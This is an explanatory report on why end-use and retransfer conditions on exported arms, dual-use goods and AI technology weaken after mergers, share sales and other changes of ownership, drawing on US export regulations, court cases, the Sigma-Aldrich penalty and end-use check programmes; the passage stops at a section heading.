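# Why end-use conditions on transferred technology weaken after changes of ownership

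## What is an end-use condition, and what counts as a change of ownership?

An end-use condition is a limit on what a recipient may do with transferred technology, where they may use it, and with whom they may share it. Governments attach such limits to the weapons, machine tools, chips, software and training that they sell abroad or let their companies sell. A buyer might promise to use a radar only for self-defence, or to ask the supplying government before reselling it. After delivery, the supplying government relies mostly on that promise to control the radar.

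The radar may work for thirty years, long enough for companies to merge, fail or sell off divisions, and for governments to fall. A new owner may feel less bound by a promise it never made. No known dataset links violations of end-use conditions to changes of ownership, so testing this idea requires combining evidence from law, inspection records and individual cases. It also requires establishing exactly who promised what and what changed hands.

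### Who promises what to whom

An imaginary American company, Alder, makes thermal cameras. Cedar, a private firm abroad, wants forty of them to watch a coastline under a contract with its government, and buys them through a local trading house, Birch. The cameras are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so Alder applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department. The application names Alder as the applicant and Birch as the purchaser. It names Cedar as both the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods) and the end user (the party that uses them).

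Before it decides, BIS requires signed promises from the foreign side for certain military items and can ask for them in other cases, according to *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. Suppose it asks for them here. Cedar describes how it will use the cameras. Cedar and Birch each certify, in wording that BIS prescribes, that they will not resell or re-export the cameras to an unapproved country, or to anyone likely to use them in a way that contradicts the statement. They also promise to send Alder a replacement statement promptly if the facts or their intentions materially change.

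Under the eCFR text, the person who signs must have "power and authority to control the use and disposition of the licensed items". After a takeover, the manager who signed may keep the same job but lose that power, which is what gave the signature its value.

If BIS approves the application, Alder receives the licence and becomes responsible for it. The licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Alder usually has four years to ship. It must tell Birch and Cedar in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the licence requires it, collect their written acknowledgement. Alder can also repeat the government's conditions in its ordinary sales contracts and add its own, such as a right to stop repairs. BIS is not a party to those contracts, and Cedar's government has so far made no promises.

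Arms bring that government in. If Alder were selling equipment that the State Department classes as "significant military equipment", the application would go to the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) with a form called the DSP-83, or Nontransfer and Use Certificate. The U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* estimates 2,947 of these a year. The form printed with the U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for DSP-83* (2005) gives each party its own box:

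- Birch, here the "foreign consignee", certifies that it is importing the goods for Cedar, and that it will report any change of facts or intentions to Alder.
- Cedar certifies that it is the end user and will not pass the goods to any other person, or out of the country, without the State Department's written approval.
- Cedar's government, when the State Department requests it, certifies that it will not authorise re-export without American approval. If the goods are for its armed forces, it also accepts limits on their purpose.
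- Alder certifies only that it did not alter the form after the others signed.

On that edition of the form, Birch's box includes a duty to report changed facts and Cedar's does not. Cedar therefore did not undertake to report changes, although it would keep the goods for years and Birch, the trading house, might hold them for only a few weeks.

Other countries rely on similar documents. In *The Arms Trade Treaty*, Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) distinguish an end-user certificate, which the importing state's authorities issue for a state recipient, from an end-user statement, which a private importer issues for itself. The Belgian research institute GRIP explains in *Tackling (Arms)Diversion* that a certificate can form part of the conditions on the export licence.

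The chain is shortest when the US government is the seller. It signs a letter of offer and acceptance with the foreign government, on standard terms that are the same for every buyer. According to DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a chapter from the Pentagon's textbook on arms sales, the buyer becomes the owner but agrees to get written US consent before transferring title or possession to anyone other than its own officers, employees and agents, or those of the United States.

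### Purpose, retransfer and security

The same terms let American officials verify the "use, transfer, and security" of what they sold, and those words cover most end-use conditions.

Purpose limits restrict what the item may be used for. The DSCU chapter lists permitted purposes including internal security, legitimate self-defence, collective action consistent with the UN Charter, and building public works in less developed countries. Retransfer limits restrict who else may have the item. Domit and colleagues describe three common versions: no re-export at all, no re-export without the original exporter's prior written consent, and re-export where the exporter expressly allowed it at the outset. Security limits set how well the holder must guard the item, which under American terms means about as well as the United States would.

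A change of ownership affects some of these limits more than others. If investors buy Cedar and leave the cameras on the same towers doing the same job, the purpose has not changed and nobody has shipped anything. But different people may now be able to study the equipment or read its manuals, which is a question of security. If the new owners move the cameras to a sister company, the limit on retransfer applies.

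Much then depends on how the conditions are worded, and the wording is inconsistent. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-user documents linked to diverted arms, meaning arms that had reached an unauthorised user or use. Domit and colleagues report that almost all of the documents banned re-export, but in 19 different wordings. In one example they give, Switzerland exported more than 225,000 grenades in 2003 to a Middle Eastern country that had signed a declaration against re-export. The next year that country gave some of them to another government, which lost them, and in 2021 investigators documented a Swiss-made grenade in Syria's Aleppo Governorate. The Swiss authorities treated the gift as a diversion, but their declaration had not clearly distinguished re-export from a donation or a loan, and they rewrote it in 2012. Since the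 earlier declaration was unclear even about gifts, it is unlikely to have settled what happens in a merger.

### Goods, services and information

Cameras and grenades are goods, and each one is in a single place at a time, so an inspector can count them and a supplier can ask for them back. When arms were supplied as a grant, the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the recipient to return articles it no longer needs for their original purpose, unless the President agrees to something else.

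A service is work that people do, such as training pilots or running a surveillance network. A defence service is help, training or operation that a supplier gives a foreign person in connection with controlled military or intelligence equipment. American firms often provide it under a technical assistance agreement, a contract that the State Department must approve. The supplier can stop work, but trainees keep what they have learned and take it to their next employer. The U.S. Department of State's *Clauses required both in manufacturing license agreements and technical assistance agreements* are meant to restrict where that knowledge goes. They bar the recipient from passing the service, the technical data or anything made from them to another foreign person unless the agreement, an exemption or the department allows it.

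Information is even harder to control, because a holder can give away a copy and keep the original. BIS licensing rules reflect this by capping the quantity and value of physical commodities but not of software or technology. A licence to release technology to a company also covers its permanent, regular foreign employees at the approved site, unless they are barred individuals or a licence condition excludes them. New management can therefore change who knows the technology by replacing staff, without any shipment that customs could detect.

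The question arises for artificial intelligence in all these forms. AI chips are goods, and BIS licenses their export. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are information, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Hosted access, in which a customer uses a model or chip over a network while the supplier keeps possession, is a service that the supplier can cut off. The foreign partners that receive the chips, weights or access are often companies, whose shareholders can sell their shares.

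### How the holder can change

"Change of ownership" is loose shorthand for change of control, which is any event after which different people can direct a company or an asset, whether or not legal title moves. For each kind of event, it helps to ask whether the legal person that made the promise still exists afterwards. A legal person here is a company or state that the law treats as able to own things and sign contracts. The answers below describe the usual position, but national laws vary.

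| Event | What happens to Cedar | Does the promisor still exist? | Who has the cameras? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Its shareholders sell to new ones | Yes, the same company | Cedar |
| Sale of assets | It sells the cameras, alone or with the business around them | Yes, but without the cameras | The buyer |
| Merger | It combines with another company | Yes if Cedar is the surviving company; otherwise no, and its duties normally pass to the survivor | The surviving company |
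| Spin-off | It puts its coastal business into a new company with separate shares | Yes, but the new company signed nothing | Usually the new company |
| Insolvency | An administrator or court takes over from the directors and may sell what Cedar owns | Yes at first; liquidation ends it | The administrator, then whoever buys |
| Nationalisation | The state takes its shares or its property | Usually yes, though perhaps as an empty shell | Cedar under state direction, or the state |
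| Change of government | Nothing directly, though its main customer has new leaders | Yes; a state's promises normally outlast its governments | Cedar |
| Contract and staff move | Its customer gives the work to a rival, which hires Cedar's people | Yes | Perhaps still Cedar, but the know-how has left |

In most rows the promisor survives, but it may no longer control the technology. After an asset sale, Cedar is still bound by its promise but can do nothing about the cameras. If its shares are sold instead, Cedar remains bound and keeps the cameras, but new people decide what to do with them.

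The usual idea of diversion fits this last case badly. The article *Preventing Diversion*, on the Arms Trade Treaty, defines diversion as a movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use, but when investors buy shares in Cedar, the cameras stay where they were. American rules also differ on such a sale. The law firm Freshfields notes that federal purchasing rules require no new agreement when a contractor's shares change hands and the contractor carries on, whereas BIS tells licensees to submit a new application after a change in ownership of a party on an export licence.

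Alder can change owners too. It holds the records of what it shipped, and Birch and Cedar must notify it when the facts change. If Alder's new owner closes the compliance office, Cedar could keep reporting as required without anyone reading its reports.

### Three ways a condition can weaken

A condition has *lapsed* when it no longer binds whoever holds the technology. This can happen because the holder never signed and no law transfers the promise to them. A condition can also lapse without a change of ownership. For instance, conditions on a BIS licence end once the goods become exportable without a licence, though the general export rules still apply. Drafters can guard against some kinds of lapse. The State Department's required clauses keep every provision that refers to the US government binding "on the parties" after a technical assistance agreement ends, but a firm that was never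 a party is bound only if the obligation has another source.

A condition is *unchecked* when it still binds but nobody checks whether it is being followed. In 2014 Belarus delivered four Mi-24P attack helicopters to the United Arab Emirates, and in 2015 one of them turned up at an airbase in eastern Libya. Domit and colleagues report that Belarus told a UN panel the Emirates had never asked permission to pass it on. The Emirates' promise still applied, but the transfer came to light only when UN investigators looked into breaches of the Libyan arms embargo. The Emirates had no new owner or regime in the meantime, so not every broken promise results from a change of ownership.

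A condition is *unenforced* when someone has checked, found a violation and done nothing about it. The law can allow this. Under the U.S. Code, a country loses further aid if the President determines in writing, or Congress finds by joint resolution, that it has substantially violated the terms of an American arms grant. The President must report promptly to Congress on learning of a possible violation, but the statute does not require either of them to reach a finding, so a violation can be publicly known and carry no penalty.

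Each failure needs a different remedy. Better drafting can stop a condition from lapsing, but it doesn't provide inspectors, and an inspector's report has little effect if the supplying government would rather keep the customer than enforce the condition.

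## Does the law carry the condition over to a new owner?

Often it does, but this depends on what the condition is attached to. Export law attaches some conditions to the item, and these bind whoever holds it. A licence attaches others to the people it names, and a contract binds the parties that signed it. Alder's forty cameras came with all three kinds, so a new owner of Cedar, or of the cameras, may be bound by some conditions but not others.

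### The item and the licence

Controlled goods of American origin stay under American re-export rules wherever they are and whoever owns them. If a new owner wants to sell the cameras to a third country, it needs the same permission Cedar would have needed, even if it has never heard of Alder. The Department of State tries to make sure that buyers of arms made abroad under an American licence know about such controls. The foreign manufacturer must state in each contract or invoice that the goods are under US control and that nobody may pass them to another country or person without approval, even as part of another product.

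A new owner can also be penalised for violations committed before the purchase. *International Trade Issues and Successor Liability Concerns* (Bodle, Gatti and Yeamans, 2012) describes how Qioptiq, a Luxembourg-based company, bought another foreign firm that had earlier moved American defence articles from one foreign country to another without permission. Qioptiq agreed in December 2008 to pay DDTC a $25 million fine.

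The rule that travels with the item, though, is a general one. The specific promise that these forty cameras would be used to watch a coastline appears only in Cedar's statement and Alder's licence. A second owner could use them to watch a prison without shipping anything across a border. BIS still treats a change of use or user within one country as a transfer, but whether that transfer needs permission depends on the item, the country and the terms of the licence.

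A BIS licence does not pass automatically to a new holder. Section 750.10 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, governs transfers. ACC Docket's guide for company lawyers, *A Lean Approach to Evaluating and Addressing Export Compliance Issues*, describes the procedure. If Alder sold its camera business to another American firm, Alder would send BIS the facts of the deal, a list of its outstanding licences and a request to transfer them. The buyer would write to Alder, confirming that it was eligible, accepting the responsibilities attached to the licences, and agreeing to show BIS its records on request.

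All of this concerns the exporter. If Cedar is sold, Alder keeps the licence and has nothing to transfer, so it should follow BIS's advice and apply for a new one. While the cameras are still in Alder's warehouse, BIS can then decide whether they go to Cedar under its new owner. Once they have been on the towers for six years, Alder has no shipment to withhold and little reason to apply.

### When the American arms supplier is sold

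The State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are more demanding. American companies that make or export arms must register with DDTC, and section 122.4 tells them what to do when they change hands. Suppose that Alder makes military cameras and trains Cedar's operators under a technical assistance agreement, and that a foreign investor wants to buy Alder. Under the rule as FindLaw (2025) reproduces it, the sale would go like this:

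1. At least 60 days beforehand, Alder tells DDTC that a foreign person intends to take ownership or control. Giving notice does not amount to getting approval. Alder still needs separate permission before it shows the investor any controlled technical data, including data that the investor would like to see before naming a price.
2. Within five days after the sale, a senior officer sends DDTC a signed notice of the change. An American buyer would skip the 60-day notice but not this one.
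3. The new company lists the licences under which it still has goods to ship. DDTC will consider any licence missing from the list invalid, and ACC Docket warns that the company cannot use the others until DDTC approves their amendment.
4. Within 60 days of notifying DDTC, the company files an amendment to each agreement, signed by the new American company, the old one and Cedar. DDTC can allow more time.

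According to Bodle and colleagues, DDTC also requires a registered buyer to declare that it "assumes all rights, responsibilities, liability, and obligations" attached to the acquired company's approvals. One sale can affect many approvals, so in guidance archived in 2013, DDTC let companies change the American party's name on all of them with a single request.

The penalty for missing the amendment deadline has become less strict. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), an agreement that the parties had not amended in time "will be considered invalid", and the rule did not mention extensions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records by registrants* (2010) had the same wording. Today such an agreement "may be considered invalid".

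The old wording gave Alder a strong reason to file on time, because a missed deadline ended its authority to keep training Cedar. But it also put Cedar's promises in doubt, because the clause that preserves them applies after an agreement's "termination", and an invalid agreement may not count as a terminated one. Under the new wording, DDTC can keep the agreement and Cedar's promises in force until the paperwork is complete. But nobody can tell from the rule alone whether an unamended agreement is still valid.

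### When the foreign recipient is sold

Section 122.4 does not apply to Cedar. A State Department notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the duty to report mergers and acquisitions as one for registrants, and Cedar is a foreign customer, not a registrant. Cedar's duties come from its agreement with Alder, which the parties cannot amend without the State Department's approval.

In further guidance archived in 2013, DDTC treated a change of name differently from a change of owner. If Cedar had only changed its name, and DDTC had reviewed the change, Alder could file a minor amendment within 60 days of hearing from Cedar. If Cedar's ownership had changed, Alder had to submit a full amendment and DDTC had to approve it.

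Learn Export Compliance's *DDTC Announces Policy for Non-US Entity Name Changes* lists some of the questions DDTC asked the companies. DDTC asked whether the foreign company was owned or controlled by anyone from a country on its restricted list, to which the United States generally refuses arms. If the new owner was not supposed to have access to the equipment or data, DDTC asked how the company would prevent that access. The foreign company also had to declare that it assumed all obligations for articles it had already received and would comply with every limit in DDTC's approvals.

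So the arms rules carry conditions over to a recipient's new owner, provided DDTC finds out about the sale. Alder could file only after hearing from Cedar. Cedar's non-transfer certificate did not oblige it to report changes, so unless their agreement required notice, Alder might learn of the sale from news reports.

Most of the other safeguards apply when goods or rights are transferred. Under a manufacturing licence agreement, a foreign firm makes arms to an American design, and the Department of State requires one party to file an annual report of all sales. If the arms are significant military equipment, their end user must sign a non-transfer certificate before receiving them. Rules the department published in 2023 require any sub-licence to repeat every provision that refers to the US government.

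These rules pass conditions from one buyer to the next, but when Cedar's shares are sold, the items themselves have no new buyer. Nobody writes a new invoice or signs a new certificate, and the annual report covers sales of arms, not of shares. A signature from the recipient's own government may be the most durable safeguard, because that government will remain after Cedar's shareholders have sold. The department normally requires this signature for classified items and can require it for others.

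### Why contracts seldom follow the goods

Alder could try to fill these gaps with its own sales contract. Suppose the contract forbids Cedar from reselling the cameras without Alder's consent, and Cedar sells them anyway to a rival, Dogwood. Alder can sue Cedar for breaking the contract, but Dogwood never agreed to it.

Courts have long allowed some restrictions on land to bind later owners. In *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928), Zechariah Chafee, a law professor at Harvard, considered whether they should do the same for goods, which judges had mostly refused to do. Caution made practical sense because goods move around, change hands quickly and, unlike land, usually have no public records in which a buyer can look up restrictions. Chafee did not rule out exceptions, but ordinary commercial restrictions on goods still seldom bind a later buyer.

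The US Supreme Court decided in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a seller cannot use patent law to enforce conditions on a product's later owners. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies, including Impression Products, acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement. The court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, whatever the customer had agreed to and whether the sale took place in the US or abroad. Lexmark could enforce its contracts only against its own customers.

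The ruling concerns sales. A supplier that leases its equipment keeps title, which gives it a better claim against whoever ends up holding the equipment. The ruling does not affect export law, because the government's power over a re-export does not depend on a patent or the holder's agreement.

### Takeovers and non-assignment clauses

If Dogwood buys Cedar itself rather than the cameras, Alder may try to rely on a non-assignment clause, which forbids a party from transferring the contract to someone else without consent. Whether a takeover breaches such a clause can depend on which company survives.

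In *PPG v. Guardian* (1979), a glass company called Permaglass held patent licences involving PPG, another glassmaker. Permaglass merged into Guardian and ceased to exist, and Guardian argued that the licences had passed to it automatically under the law of mergers. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the merger counted as a transfer of the licences and that PPG had not consented to it.

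*Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013) reached the opposite result. The drug company Roche had bought a firm called BioVeris through a reverse triangular merger. In this kind of deal, the buyer merges an empty company it has set up into the target, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary. Meso Scale argued that the deal broke a clause in its contract with BioVeris against assignment "by operation of law or otherwise", and pointed out that Roche had later shut down BioVeris's business. The Delaware Court of Chancery found no assignment, because BioVeris still existed and held its own contracts.

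A federal court in California reached the opposite conclusion in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), where it treated a similar takeover as an unauthorised transfer of a software licence. The Delaware court declined to follow that decision, so the protection a supplier gets from a standard non-assignment clause depends on which court hears the dispute.

### One company, three deals

The differences are clear when we compare the ways Dogwood, which is based in Cedar's country, could acquire the coastal business. Suppose Cedar holds the dual-use cameras, a DDTC-approved training agreement, and a supply contract with a non-assignment clause governed by Delaware law.

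In an *asset sale*, Cedar sells Dogwood the cameras and tries to transfer its contracts too. The re-export rules still apply to the cameras. Cedar cannot transfer the supply contract without Alder's consent, so Dogwood may own cameras that nobody will repair. Dogwood is not a party to the training agreement either, and Alder cannot train Dogwood's staff until DDTC approves. To get repairs or training, Dogwood therefore has to approach Alder, which then has to approach DDTC.

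In a *share sale*, Cedar's shareholders sell their shares to Dogwood, and Cedar keeps its assets and is still bound by its promises. The non-assignment clause does not apply, because Cedar has assigned nothing. DDTC's guidance calls for an approved amendment, and BIS's advice calls for a new licence application if Alder still has cameras to ship. But Dogwood gets control of the technology without needing anything from Alder, whose trainers may keep visiting as before.

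A *reverse triangular merger*, if the law of Cedar's country allows one, has much the same result. Cedar survives as Dogwood's subsidiary, and Alder cannot object under *Meso Scale*, though it might be able to under the reasoning in *SQL Solutions*. If Dogwood had merged Cedar into itself and Cedar had ceased to exist, Alder would have a much better case under *PPG*.

The asset sale looks the riskiest legally, because the cameras pass to a new owner without Cedar's promises, but it is also the deal the supplier is most likely to notice. A share sale leaves every promise in force, but the supplier is less likely to notice it and so may not check whether any of them are being kept.

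### Sigma-Aldrich

A buyer can inherit the previous owner's promises and also liability for its past violations, which is called successor liability. The leading case on successor liability under American export controls arose from a purchase of poisons.

On April 9, 1997, Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company in St. Louis, bought Research Biochemicals Limited Partnership for about $18 million. The partnership sold toxins to research laboratories, including tetrodotoxin, the poison found in puffer fish. Some of these toxins could also be used as weapons. Exporters needed a licence to send them even to Germany or Japan, but the partnership had been shipping them without one. Sigma-Aldrich's lawyer, Stanley Marcuss, told the trade newsletter WTTL that the partnership had missed a 1994 rule change.

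The shipments continued under the new owner. The case file of the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, lists unlicensed exports on April 4, five days before the purchase, and another on April 10, the day after. A new Sigma-Aldrich subsidiary took over the business and made 188 unlicensed exports by late April 1998. Marcuss said the company found the problem after bringing the business under its own export management system, and that BIS had approved every licence it then applied for. On that account, the change of owner did not cause the violations, and it ended them after a year.

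The agency charged the subsidiary and two parent companies, including for exports made before they owned the business. They asked administrative law judge Peter Fitzpatrick to dismiss the charges over those earlier exports. They argued that the export rules did not provide for successor liability, and that it was unfair to punish innocent buyers when the agency could still pursue the seller. The parents also argued that they had bought shares in a partnership, not its assets.

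Fitzpatrick refused in August 2002. Penalties applied to any "person", a term that includes corporations, and federal rules of interpretation extended it to their successors. The judge then turned to the traditional rule that someone who buys only a company's assets does not take on its liabilities. The rule has four exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liabilities.
- The deal amounts to a merger.
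- The buyer is merely a continuation of the seller.
- The parties made the deal fraudulently, to escape liability.

Courts usually find a "mere continuation" only if the seller's shareholders keep a stake in the new company, so a cash sale usually rules it out. In labour and environmental cases, some courts had dropped that requirement and looked for "substantial continuity" instead. They considered whether the buyer kept the same staff, premises, products, name and operations, and whether it presented itself to the public as the same business. Fitzpatrick adopted this test for export controls because companies could defeat the controls' national security purpose if a change of corporate form wiped out liability.

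In Fitzpatrick's view, the subsidiary met the test. It had taken all the partnership's assets, agreed to perform its contracts, and continued its export practices "without interruption". The seller was a dissolved shell with no significant assets. The parents' position was less clear because the documents left doubt about who had bought what. The judge set a hearing for November.

The companies settled that month for $1.76 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement covered 318 charges: 80 exports before the purchase, 188 after it, 25 false statements and 25 failures to keep records. Sigma-Aldrich told WTTL that the exports were worth about $200,000. According to FreightWaves' *Biological Toxins Shipper Pays $1.76 Million for Export Violations*, the penalty was lower because the Commerce Department had evidence that nobody used the shipments to make weapons.

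Officials called the case a precedent. Marcuss replied that the order was "in no way a dispositive ruling", and he had a point, since Fitzpatrick had only refused to dismiss the charges. The judge may not have needed the broader test, because the order records that the subsidiary had agreed to assume the partnership's existing liabilities. Under the traditional rule, that is enough to make the buyer liable. The parents, however, disputed that they had bought any liabilities.

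The broader test also lost some of its support in 2003, when an appeals court agreed with a company that a later Supreme Court ruling had superseded *B.F. Goodrich v. Betkoski* (1996), a pollution case and one of the decisions Fitzpatrick cited. The 2003 appeal, which Justia reproduces, concerned a New York landfill.

Bodle and colleagues noted in 2012 that no federal court had upheld or struck down BIS's use of successor liability. Companies have reason to settle, because litigation is slow and expensive and a company that sues BIS may need a licence from it soon afterwards. The rule has therefore rested more on settlements than on court rulings.

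### Does punishing the buyer preserve the condition?

One objection to successor liability is that it punishes past violations without controlling later use of the technology. *BIS Slaps Defunct Company with Suspended Export Denial Order* (Burns, 2014) describes a $45,000 fine on C.A. Litzler, which in 2011 had bought the assets of a firm that exported a machine without a licence in 2005. Litzler paid nine years after the export, and the fine did not restrict how the machine's holder could use it. BIS also barred the original exporter, by then an empty shell, from exporting for three years, but immediately suspended the order.

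Buyers can also protect themselves financially by holding back part of the price until the danger of a penalty has passed, or by making the seller promise to reimburse them. *Buyer Beware* (Barker, Lee and Ginsberg, 2007) reports that enforcement officials have questioned such reimbursement terms because the terms suggest that the parties regard violations as a cost of doing business.

A buyer who may have to pay for a seller's past violations has a reason to look for them before buying, and may stop any it finds. Barker and colleagues give an example. While General Dynamics was buying units of General Motors, it investigated their exports and found violations, and the government received a voluntary disclosure. The State Department set a $20 million fine, but General Dynamics had to pay only $5 million of it and could spend that on its own compliance. Boeing fared worse after buying a satellite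 business from Hughes in 2000. Years earlier, the business had helped Chinese companies analyse failed rocket launches, and Boeing and Hughes jointly paid $32 million.

The incentive continues after the purchase. Shapiro (2004), in *Mergers, Acquisitions And Due Diligence In International Trade*, points out that a buyer that carries on the seller's unlawful practices creates new liability of its own. The State Department has also used settlements to bind future owners, which comes close to attaching a condition to the business itself. Bodle and colleagues describe agreements under which a company that has broken the arms rules must tell any future buyer about its obligations, and the buyer must assume them.

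This reply is persuasive for American exporters, though a buyer's investigation can miss problems. Marcuss said that Sigma-Aldrich had looked into the toxin business before buying it, and that the seller had given assurances that "its regulatory house was in order". The company thought its checks were adequate for an $18 million deal.

The argument is weaker for a recipient such as Cedar. Dogwood's lawyers would need a reason to search old certificates for promises about how Cedar may use its cameras, which is a different job from checking whether past exports had licences. Qioptiq paid its fine from Luxembourg, but a foreign buyer with no assets in the United States and no wish to buy more from American suppliers has much less to fear from DDTC.

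## What do end-use checks on exported arms find, and what do they miss?

A condition can bind Cedar's new owner even if nobody checks whether the owner is following it. American officials inspect exported equipment under three programmes, and the one that applies depends on how Cedar got its cameras. If Alder had sold Cedar military cameras under a State Department licence, DDTC could check on them through Blue Lantern. If the US government had sold the cameras to Cedar's government, the Pentagon would monitor them through Golden Sentry. BIS is responsible for checking the dual-use cameras in the original example, as it would be for AI chips in a foreign data centre.

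All three programmes find problems. Only Blue Lantern has a check designed for recipients that another company has bought, and DDTC seems to use it rarely.

### Blue Lantern: commercial arms sales

DDTC cannot look into every sale, so it concentrates on those that seem suspicious. *Export Controls*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists three ways a case can start. An analyst may notice a warning sign, such as an unusual shipping route. Another official or agency may refer the case. Or a name on the application may match DDTC's Watch List, a database of companies and people that need a closer look.

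DDTC then sends a cable to the US embassy, where officials write to the host government or the company. Before DDTC issues a licence, the officials might ask Cedar whether it ordered forty cameras. After delivery, they would ask whether the cameras arrived and whether Cedar is using them as the licence allows. DDTC also recommends visiting the site, especially if the company is new, because a visit can reveal facts about ownership and inventory that a letter would not. The embassy reports its findings, and DDTC closes the case as favourable or unfavourable. After an unfavourable result, DDTC can refuse or revoke the licence, add conditions, or refer the case to investigators.

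In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, DDTC started checks on more than 390 licences and applications in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable. The leading reasons were:

- The foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases).
- Officials had derogatory information about the party or thought it unreliable (29).
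- They could not confirm that it had ordered or received the goods (20).
- They could not confirm that it existed (9).
- It had no secure storage (5).

These add up to 118, while 27 percent of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason.

Few of these reasons amount to evidence that someone misused the goods, so the unfavourable rate is better read as a measure of how often officials were left with doubts. A company that refuses to answer may be hiding a diversion, or it may just resent the questions. In fiscal 2022, DDTC closed 226 checks and found 67 unfavourable, but the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (WTTL) reports that DDTC documented no potential or actual diversion that year. It did identify three unauthorised re-exports or retransfers, which most definitions of diversion would include, so the programme evidently uses a narrower one.

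The unfavourable rate also does not apply to arms exports in general, because DDTC picks cases that already look risky. In fiscal 2021 it started checks on 281 of 19,125 licences and requests, or under 2 percent. The rate varies a good deal. In fiscal 2024 it was 36 percent, with 123 of 341 closed cases found unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In South and Central Asia it rose from about 17 percent to 50 percent the following year, but that region had only 4 percent of new checks, so a few cases could explain the rise.

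### Golden Sentry: government sales

The Golden Sentry program covers arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon agency that manages these transfers, relies on military staff at American embassies for most of the checks. DSCA's manual sets out two levels of monitoring in *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*.

Routine monitoring applies to nearly everything. Staff look at American equipment while visiting a base for another reason, and must record an observation at least once a quarter. Observing a single item meets that requirement, even in a country with thousands of American vehicles, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Even so, one official on such a visit noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the army had passed them to a unit the United States had not authorised.

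Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. Embassy staff must see every item and match its serial number within 90 days of delivery, and again within a year of each count. They also inspect the recipient's storage sites. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. Officials at another embassy said a count there had revealed the loss of some night-vision devices.

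The level of monitoring depends largely on the kind of weapon. Under DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update*, issued in May 2026, officials consider whether losing an item would expose critical military technology or compromise its built-in encryption. They also consider whether terrorists could easily carry and hide it, as they could a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile.

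Counting missiles shows whether a government still has them, but little about how it uses its other American weapons. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect use for unauthorised purposes. In 2024, the Pentagon and the State Department were planning a study of the problem.

War can keep inspectors out. Since 2022 DSCA has let some recipients in hostile areas count their own equipment, sometimes with barcode scanners, and report the results. The Intercept (2025) reported that Pentagon watchdogs at first criticised the tracking of sensitive items in Ukraine, then found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded enhanced monitoring. Ukraine had strong reasons to cooperate, so the same effort might achieve less elsewhere.

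### BIS: dual-use goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a licence. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an official tries to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the approved user has them. BIS's own export control officers, stationed at American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

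BIS made several times as many checks as DDTC, but its annual report doesn't give the results, so readers can't tell whether the officers found nearly every item in place or failed to find hundreds.

Auditors have raised doubts about how BIS manages end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check Performance* (2020) found that poorly defined procedures made it harder to track how well the checks were working. A later GAO review of firearms exports examined checks that BIS leaves to the Commerce Department's trade-promotion staff. Those staff might help a foreign firearms distributor do business with American exporters and later have to inspect it. Reporting a problem could then restrict the exports they had promoted.

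### Does a change of owner prompt a check?

Suppose a BIS officer visits the coast the week after Dogwood buys Cedar's shares. She finds forty cameras on the right towers, with the right serial numbers, pointed at the sea. Unless she asks who owns Cedar, she has no reason to report a problem.

In fiscal 2019 the State Department added "foreign acquisition of foreign defense entities" checks to Blue Lantern. They cover companies that may pose a risk of diversion because another foreign entity has acquired them. According to GAO, officials review the company's management structure and security controls. If Cedar held military cameras, officials would check who now gives the company orders and whether Dogwood's staff can get at the equipment.

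The State Department told GAO, during an audit that ended in September 2022, that it had made about 50 of these checks since 2019. They cover companies in certain countries of concern, and DDTC must first learn of the acquisition. The department usually leaves them out of its published totals, on the grounds that they examine a company's relationship with its parent rather than a particular export. WTTL's summary of the fiscal 2022 report mentions several but gives no separate results for them. Nobody has published a count of foreign arms recipients that changed owners, so the share of relevant acquisitions that were checked is unknown.

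Golden Sentry has no equivalent and usually doesn't need one, because the recipients it monitors are usually governments. Political upheaval can lead to more monitoring. DSCA considers a region's stability when it plans inspection visits, and tells embassy staff to ask for guidance when "changing events" make them worry about American equipment. If intelligence suggests misuse, DSCA can order a special inspection.

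When a government wants to transfer American arms to a company, the State Department must approve the transfer and asks for assurances from both the company and the government with legal authority over it. As with the DSP-83, the government's assurance would still apply after the company was sold. But DSCA's rules do not call for a new assurance or a special visit when the company changes owners, so embassy staff would have to notice on their own that people outside the approved group could now access the equipment.

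BIS's annual report doesn't mention any checks for changes of ownership either. BIS advises applying for a new licence after such a change, which could lead to a pre-licence check, but it made only 54 of those checks that year.

### What became of 158 incidents

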